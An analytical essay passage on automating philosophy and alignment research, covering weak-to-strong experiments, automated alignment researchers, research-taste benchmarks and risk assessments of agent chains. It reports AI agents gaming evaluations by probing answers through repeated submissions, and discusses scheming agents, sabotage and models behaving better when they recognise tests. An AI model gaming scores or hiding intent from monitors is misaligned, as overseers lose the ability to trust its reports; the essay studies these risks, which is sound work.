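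For harder questions, Bentham's Bulldog compares AI with people. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for correct philosophy, yet people seem to know some philosophical truths, so general intelligence may bring philosophical ability with it. This argument assumes that people have such knowledge, and philosophers' answers to the disease problem show that some of their judgments are unstable. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, without correcting errors in their starting points.

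One objection is that the model will also absorb human mistakes, as with the aether. A model trained in 1550 on everything written up to then would know Aristotle's argument for slavery and the arguments against it. Which side it took would depend heavily on post-training, and so on the people who graded its answers. Many graders of the time would have marked down a call to free every slave because it sounded absurd. In a conversation for Forethought, a research organisation, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss a similar danger for future AI, that selecting against moral conclusions people find "weird" could lock in something mediocre.

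Human writing need not strictly limit a model's ethical judgment. The 1550 model might have applied its graders' own principles against cruelty to cases where the graders did not. But a model that removes contradictions can also do so in the wrong direction, for example by treating the killing of dogs for food as acceptable because people accept killing pigs.

*MoReBench* offers weak evidence that models reason better within moral theories that people have written more about. Models asked to reason within a particular theory averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, but 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character. The researchers suggest that the first two may be more common in academic writing, though other features of training could also explain the gap.

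### Carlsmith on ability and inclination

Carlsmith distinguishes between whether an AI system can do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection and whether it will. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably have this ability, though perhaps later than one would like, and worries more about whether it will use it. A very capable system could know exactly how people would extend the idea of honesty to a new situation and still act on a different idea.

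Manipulation shows why this could matter. Almost everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is less clear, and an AI system that could predict people's reactions very accurately would face much stranger cases. Asking the person might not settle them, because the person might approve of the system's plan when it is described one way and object when it is described another. The disease experiment is some evidence for this.

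Under the proposed remedy, developers would first train models on excellent human philosophical reasoning, especially cases where someone has to apply a concept to a new practical situation, since academic papers are mostly about general theory. The best human judges would then grade arguments they could not have produced themselves. Researchers would also give models time to reflect, and would study how the models' views changed.

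Carlsmith doesn't think developers have to solve ethics first. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that lying about one's motives and killing people are wrong, and many philosophical mistakes do limited damage that people can correct later. Developers could therefore start with systems that avoid the obvious wrongs and get their help researching the remaining ethical questions. Manipulation is an exception, because the systems helping with this research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

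### Wei Dai's worry that philosophy will lag

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has argued for years that AI may speed up science and technology while philosophy falls behind. People would then have to make decisions about powerful new technologies without the understanding to decide well.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to its difficulty with hands, which image generators at the time often drew with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, and each showed only part of the hand. Dai did not expect this to be hard to fix, because anyone can spot a sixth finger and developers can take more photographs. Good philosophy is scarce in the training data too, but people can't quickly produce more of it or easily tell whether a model has improved.

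An earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), explains why imitation might fail. Unlike mathematicians, who can settle a dispute with a proof, philosophers have no guarantee that any number of arguments and counterarguments will settle theirs. Dai divides a philosopher's work into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. A model might learn from human examples how to evaluate ideas. Learning to propose important ones is harder because there are few examples. The gradual change happens in people's heads and leaves little record to train on.

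Replying to Carlsmith in the discussion of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai adds that human graders are slow and expensive, and that very capable models could learn to exploit them. The experiments with AI judges support this second point. Dai also points out that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict one another. A developer who trains a model on every tradition copies these disagreements, and choosing only one imposes it on everybody else.

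The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his subject suggests a more hopeful forecast. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he sees philosophy as one more science, with methods that overlap with those of other sciences and progress that comes through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy. The essay leans towards the view of Dai, who objects in the discussion below it that people have formal accounts of mathematics and scientific reasoning but nothing similar for philosophy.

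Even if Williamson is right about the methods, training a model to use them well requires some way to check whether it has. An experiment can show that a new theory in physics is wrong, but a new moral theory can be consistent, answer its critics and still be mistaken. The part of philosophy that matters here may therefore be the part least like other sciences.

Dai also worries that models could come to seem much better at philosophy than they are, which could make it hard to persuade people not to rely on them. In 2024 there was some protection against this because almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy.

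### Going beyond human judges

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways in which AI might improve on the people who train it. In the first, philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, the improved models grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But in each round, the model being trained may learn to exploit its grader's biases. Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires.

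Comparing different models might reveal such errors, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions on which very different approaches converge. Agreement would be good evidence if the models had learned independently, but models that share most of their training text may agree because they learned the same mistake, as most educated people in Aristotle's Athens did about slavery.

The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A developer would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. The developer would then test them on questions with known answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask the best performers about ethics.

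This needs no moral answer key, but it depends on the kind of transfer that premise 4 gives reason to doubt. A strong preference for simple theories might succeed in physics but do harm in ethics. "Maximise pleasure" is much simpler than what most people believe about right and wrong, and the developer would have no way to test whether this simplicity counts in its favour.

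## How well AI does and judges alignment research

Premise 3 is true of some parts of alignment research and false of others. Suppose a team wants to make a model lie less. It first has to decide that studying lying is worth months of work. It then invents a training method, trains the model, and counts how often the model lies on a standard set of questions. Finally, it has to work out what a lower count implies about the model's behaviour after release. The team can quickly score the training method by this count, much as programmers score a program with unit tests. It has no similar score for its decision to study lying or its conclusion about behaviour after release.

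### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, using human judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred, and the team scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

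PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that this took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. In one method, which scored 0.75 and which the researchers called "alien", an agent checked whether each example's label matched the labels of similar examples, measuring similarity with the student's internal representations. It then trained on the half that looked most reliable.

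The gains held in only some other settings. The best method also worked for checking mathematics answers and computer programs, but a second method worked for mathematics and not for programs. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not get the larger model to perform as well as it could, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

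The agents exploited the scoring too. Some changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could ignore the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The success on mathematics and code is better evidence that the best method works.

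Calculating a PGR also requires correct labels. The researchers had them, but people training a model that knows more than they do would not have them, so they would have to trust the method without being able to score it.

### Ten measured failures

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small model of two to seven billion parameters. They worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected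 methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the other. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and shares of 1 and 0 give zero.

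For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and appeared in almost all the audits in which another AI model invented new situations to provoke the misbehaviour. Some of the unseen benchmarks differed more from the originals than others. The one for hidden instructions involved an agent using tools, but the one for power seeking only used different games from the same collection. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

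The team also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but this check would catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Someone still has to judge whether a model that lies less but follows instructions less well is an improvement.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

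This comparison favoured the agents. The researchers handed in their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test a method, see what went wrong and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score contained random error, the best score would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error, on average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the two results as directly comparable. Scores on the unseen benchmarks are not inflated in this way, because the team did not use those benchmarks to pick the top method.

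The team also tested whether the agents needed a person to suggest ideas. It started 30 new runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own ideas in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, assigning each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without assigned directions, those agents soon converged on a few approaches. Chen's agents also converged, with 98% of their methods for sycophancy following one published approach. But they had started by surveying earlier work on problems that people had studied for years, so they could probably find a good starting point easily.

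People had chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the result suggests that agents can find a way to reduce a known failure without human guidance, but not that they can tell which failures matter. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

They also ran an early test closer to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about this part of alignment research, which has usable feedback and which AI does well.

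### Why ten researchers disagreed

Wen and colleagues question whether AI needs research taste, since trying many different ideas may work just as well. That is reasonable when every idea gets a score, because an agent with poor taste can try 150 methods and keep the best, wasting only computing time on the others. Without a score, it can't tell which to keep. Import AI (2026) commented that once AI could propose its own research directions effectively, people would lose "the only meaningful role" they had played in the weak-to-strong experiment.

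*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to them, then wrote new proposals to address those questions. The team kept 135, three for each of 45 questions. One proposed testing whether seeing records of its monitoring software at work helps an AI system attack that software.

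Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers scored each proposal and said how confident they were. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

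Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. It attributed 17% to misreading, 9% to not knowing about earlier work and 6% to unclear text. More careful reading could remove much of this. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Running the experiment could settle whether a technique generalises, but not whether novelty matters more than feasibility.

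Discussion increased agreement only when a researcher was very confident:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Averaging the scores of the two people in each pair gave 57%, so talking seems to have helped. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons.

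To build the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion, with each proposal limited to ten pairs. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time across the resulting 92 pairs. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't include any of the four most common proposals.

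The 77% therefore applies to comparisons that at least one researcher found easy. When the researchers had to compare any two proposals, they mostly failed to agree.

### How models scored

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. The others ranged from 41% to 59%, all close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average.

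Some evidence suggests Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the maximum. When it could see the questions behind the proposals, it scored 69% on pairs that answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question.

That figure is low because models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question better, even though they were instructed to focus on the quality of the idea. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on these pairs. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a mistake about the task that developers can correct.

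Models with greater general ability did not score higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, scored 56%. This is what premise 4 predicts, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In December 2025, the team informally tested whether AI could write good proposals. They picked the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the fellowship's real selection process without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74, the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

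### Taste or shared opinion

Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so its answers are opinions about which proposal would be better. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model could raise its score a lot by predicting what that person likes. All ten researchers came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, and may have picked up similar views there. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion.

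In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that people and AI models can each agree more among themselves than with each other when rating research ideas. Two doctoral researchers and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a reward model on each set of ratings. A reward model trained on either researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time, while those trained on the AI ratings predicted the researchers' preferences only 46–67% of the time. The reward models trained on the ratings of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted each other's preferences about 91% of the time. These two models agreed with each other more than the researchers did, but that isn't enough to show that their taste is better.

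A better test would check opinions against results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this for research on language technology in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had worked better. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five voting on each, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time.

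Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is only slightly more than chance, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with it about 69% of the time. The views the experts did share did not help them predict results. The researchers in TASTE could be better judges of safety proposals, but we can't tell that from their agreement.

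### Training on results and citations

Some feedback on research ideas exists, and developers can use it in training. The 2025 study trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. It scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged, although it got credit only if it gave the same answer when the order of the two ideas was swapped. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models did no better than guessing.

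Accuracy fell to 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas. Papers seldom report ideas that failed outright, so the model had few to learn from.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results from a model with only eight billion parameters. After it was trained to imitate the correct answers, the model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When it was trained with reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning, it scored about 71%.

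The model's reasoning was often poor. One version wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Another repeated the same few sentences before every answer. Mule and colleagues had rewarded only the right choice and the right format, so the model lost no reward for bad reasoning. The model could still help a researcher decide what to try first, but its explanations would be little use to someone who wanted to know why.

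Citations provide far more data. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for predicting which of two papers from the same field and year had received more citations, using 720,341 pairs. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The model did just as well on papers published after the training period. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics papers, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so some of the skill transferred between fields.

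The team then used a small citation predictor as the judge while training another model to propose ideas. Three AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Training with a judge that had not learned from citations gave a figure of 73%, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the gain. Nobody tested whether the ideas worked. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also trained an idea generator on citations, using more than 100,000 computer science papers.

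Researchers may cite a paper because it is useful, fashionable or wrong. One of Tong's results suggests that the model learned about popularity in general. It predicted which papers got more attention online with 86.3% accuracy, better than it predicted citations. It also predicted reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference with 88.5% accuracy, so it did learn something about what experts value. But experts can value the wrong research. A model trained on physicists' citations from 1880 would have recommended more work on the aether, which does not exist.

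Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but the specific approaches far less well. A good idea that nobody else had would score poorly on this test.

Each of these signals could mislead someone choosing alignment projects:

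| Signal | What it rewards | What it could undervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a benchmark | Beating another method on an existing test | Work showing that the test measures the wrong thing |
| Citations | Attracting other researchers' attention | Useful work on a problem that few people study |
| Experts' preferences | Matching what the raters already believe | A sound idea that the raters expect to fail |
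| Later publications | Predicting what the field will do next | A direction that the field wrongly neglects |

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

The published TASTE scores stop at models from July 2026. Tests of newer models use other measures and suggest that AI has become very good at designing studies but is not as good at choosing what to study.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments and learning from their results. In eight AI research tasks, the model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate agent wrote the code. A model would score 2 if it matched the best attempt by a human expert with half the computing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Interpreting experiments can therefore be scored too, as long as someone has set the problem and can measure progress on it.

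*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder on choosing questions and designing studies in political economy. According to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra designed the better study 93% of the time, but no OpenAI model won more than half of the comparisons on choice of question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's work on that measure. The better question was whichever one the judges preferred, so this result has the same weakness as TASTE. Anthropic, which can observe Fable 5.1 working on the company's own research, still judged it well below its human researchers and engineers.

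## What follows for automating safety research

A company that hands its safety research to AI will eventually also have it do work that has no score, such as choosing what to study and judging what the results imply about how a system will behave after release.

### A chain of AI researchers

The plan starts with a model, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. The company first confirms that Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and the human researchers then work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, Agent 1, and collect evidence on whether Agent 1 is scheming. They combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, Agent 1 goes to work on Agent 2, and so on. People do a smaller share of the research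 with each new agent, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at all of it.

Bowkis and colleagues set out this version, which draws on earlier proposals by Carlsmith and by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the current agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next.

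The main argument for the plan is speed. In 2025 Carlsmith pointed out that human researchers are few and slow. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable but not on making them safe, safety research will fall behind unless companies hold back. The plan also has a fairly modest target: an AI that is safe to use and as good at alignment research as the best people. The company doesn't need to know how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. If people could eventually have solved the whole problem themselves, they could also solve it with such an AI, probably much faster.

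AI companies have begun handing research over to their models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models and covers all AI research, not only safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of the company that includes the 26% figure, along with Amodei's reply that it is ordinary business. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes a similar situation at several companies in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks.

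A chain of this kind fails if any one handover puts an unsafe agent in charge. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one failure in ten handovers would be 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Each assessment also has to cover both whether the next agent is safe and whether people will be able to check its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

### How a careful assessment could still be wrong

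Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents and careful people could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent and the company knows it, but they set those cases aside.

The argument begins with the need to infer safety from proxies. These include honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

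The next premise is that people make systematic mistakes in judging what the proxies imply. An agent trained on their feedback will learn those mistakes, and the people who review its work will tend to share them.

Training can also shift the remaining errors towards the kinds that reviewers usually miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 calculation errors and 100 unjustified assumptions. Reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, for a total of 110 caught and 90 missed. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 10 calculation errors and 80 unjustified assumptions remain. Reviewers catch 25 of these and miss 65.

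The papers have improved, but the errors that reviewers catch fall by 77%, while the errors they miss fall by only 28%, so reviewers could easily trust the agent too much. The problem is worse if an unjustified assumption makes a paper more convincing, because reviewers would then reward the agent for making it. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but they go through far less selection for approval in years of research than the agent does in training.

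Some AI mistakes may be hard to spot because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name from which the model can infer what the test is for. A reviewer might notice this mistake, but models can pick up much subtler clues. Agents also produce a lot of research quickly, so reviewers have less time for each paper. And if agents begin to invent measures of progress as well as trying to improve them, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

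These are reasons to expect trouble, but nobody has compared the rate of hidden errors in AI and human alignment research. Doing so would require some way to find the errors.

### Why trial and error may not be enough

Scientists make systematic mistakes too, and science still progresses because those mistakes can be corrected. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The last premise in the argument is that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because the event that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

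Developers can correct only some failures after they happen. If a model oversells its programming work, users complain, and the developer can fix the next version. But if a system is capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it, waiting for the outcome would be unsafe, even though the outcome would settle the question.

Researchers can test their methods on weaker models, where a failure does little harm. But in Hogarth's terms, the learning setting then lacks part of the target setting, namely models that are good at hiding bad intentions. Current models often reveal a bad intention in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A detection method could have a perfect record on these models because they hide things badly, so that record would be little evidence that the method works on a model that hides them well.

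Carlsmith offers a more hopeful comparison with engineers, who certify rockets and nuclear reactors for conditions they have never allowed to occur. They can do this because they understand the parts well enough to predict what will happen. AI researchers can also copy a model, change almost anything inside it and run it again within minutes, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

The comparison is fair but limited. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might behave differently when it recognises an inspection, and researchers would need to understand models well enough to rule that out. In addition, the engineers' confidence came from decades of experience with systems whose basic design changed slowly.

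### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if every study is sound, somebody has to combine their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, the theory that post-training mainly selects one of the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

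Suppose the next agent is as likely to be unsafe as safe before anyone does the studies. A safe agent always gets a favourable result, and an unsafe one gets a favourable result a third of the time, so each favourable study counts three to one in favour of safety. If the studies are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The chance that the agent is unsafe is then about 1 in 59,000.

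Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe agent gets the same favourable results as a safe one. Imagine 1,000 cases with a safe agent and 1,000 with an unsafe one. All 1,000 safe agents pass every study. The assumption holds in 900 of the unsafe cases, and almost none of those agents pass all ten studies (900/59,049 is about 0.015). It fails in the other 100, and all of those agents pass. So about 9% of the agents that pass all ten studies (100 of 1,100) are unsafe.

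| Favourable studies | What they rest on | Chance that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing in common | 0.002% |
| 3 | One shared assumption | 11.8% |
| 10 | One shared assumption | 9.1% |
| 100 | One shared assumption | 9.1% |
| 10 | Two separate assumptions, with five studies on each | 1.1% |

After the first few studies that depend on the assumption, more of them add almost nothing, but one further study that did not depend on it would cut the 9.1% to 3.2%. This is a problem for a plan whose main strength is AI's ability to produce research in bulk.

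The 9% depends on how a false assumption would affect the results. If it turned every result into a coin toss, ten favourable results in a row would be evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance of an unsafe agent would be about 1 in 8,000. The dangerous assumptions are those that would make every study reassuring if they were false, such as the assumption that the agent can't recognise a test.

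In a real assessment, nobody knows the 10%, and nobody will have noticed some of the shared assumptions. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose a third paper is wrong whenever exactly one of two others is wrong, and those two are each as likely to be wrong as right. Any two of the three will look unrelated, but anyone who knows whether two of them are wrong can work out whether the third is. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time.

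Safety engineers sometimes draw a network that shows which claims depend on which, and attach probabilities to the connections. This helps with the connections they know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would be scored on how well it did. But if the original conclusions share a mistake, the new studies could score well by preserving it.

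### Anthropic's assessment and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to an overall safety assessment. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to cause problems, the particular training these models had, and the results of an alignment assessment.

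The document lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, and behave better as a result, the reassuring experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones could both be wrong for the same reason. So the four arguments should count for less than four independent ones would. The document also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but its review isn't independent evidence about models from the same company.

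Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. In METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged that the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

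Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Still, their agreement rests on the AI's limited ability, the one source of reassurance that the plan is certain to remove, because each agent in the chain is supposed to be more capable than the last.

In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic document about the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the document didn't establish this. The document drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff that had too few respondents and answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the document alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

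In both cases the reviewers accepted the answer and rejected much of the reasoning. In forecasting, people could eventually judge whose reasoning was better from a run of outcomes. In safety research, they can learn very little from the absence of a catastrophe, just as they can learn little from the dam, which will probably stand for 20 years whichever engineer is right.

Reviewers with better access still have to interpret the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed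 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for models as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works with METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She urges evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. This would help when reviewers share the same blind spots, because outsiders have different backgrounds and incentives. But publishing this evidence conflicts with companies' interest in secrecy. In the October assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had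 found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### Making more of the work measurable

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) concedes much of this. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that reasoning didn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct labels, so its methods had nothing to improve. Leike also says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce.

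But Leike thinks the plan can go ahead, because researchers have found ways to measure much of alignment. For weak-to-strong supervision, they measure the performance gap recovered. For commercial models, they use automated audits similar to those in Chen's experiment, which showed a large improvement between the Claude models of May 2025 and those of November. In tests of agents, some extra training data and prompts reduced the rate of harmful behaviour to almost zero. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

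For work without such a measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric and revising it until models find it hard to cheat. Developers could also train models on examples of good research taste. Or they could let models try many ideas, keep the interesting results, and have models replicate these many times. Leike argues that failing to automate taste wouldn't matter very much, because decisions based on it take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

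Some simple arithmetic supports the last point. Suppose such decisions take 5% of the time and AI makes everything else 20 times faster. The work then takes

0.05 + 0.95/20 = 0.0975

of the time it took before, so research goes about ten times faster with people still making every decision that calls for taste. About half of the remaining time would go on those decisions.

This is a strong argument about speed, but the time a task takes is a poor measure of its importance. A team can decide in an afternoon to spend six months on the wrong problem. Replication will expose a lucky result, but if the same model repeats a study with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same answer.

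In a comment on Leike's post, Pfau doubts that anyone can separate the 5% from the rest. An agent that writes the code for an experiment decides how to organise it, what to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Each choice takes a little judgment, and people can't check them all. Human science copes with many such choices because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, this safeguard would stop working. Pfau also expects the problem to grow, because today's models learn judgment partly from people's own plots, explanations and code, and that guidance will weaken as models move into work that no person has done.

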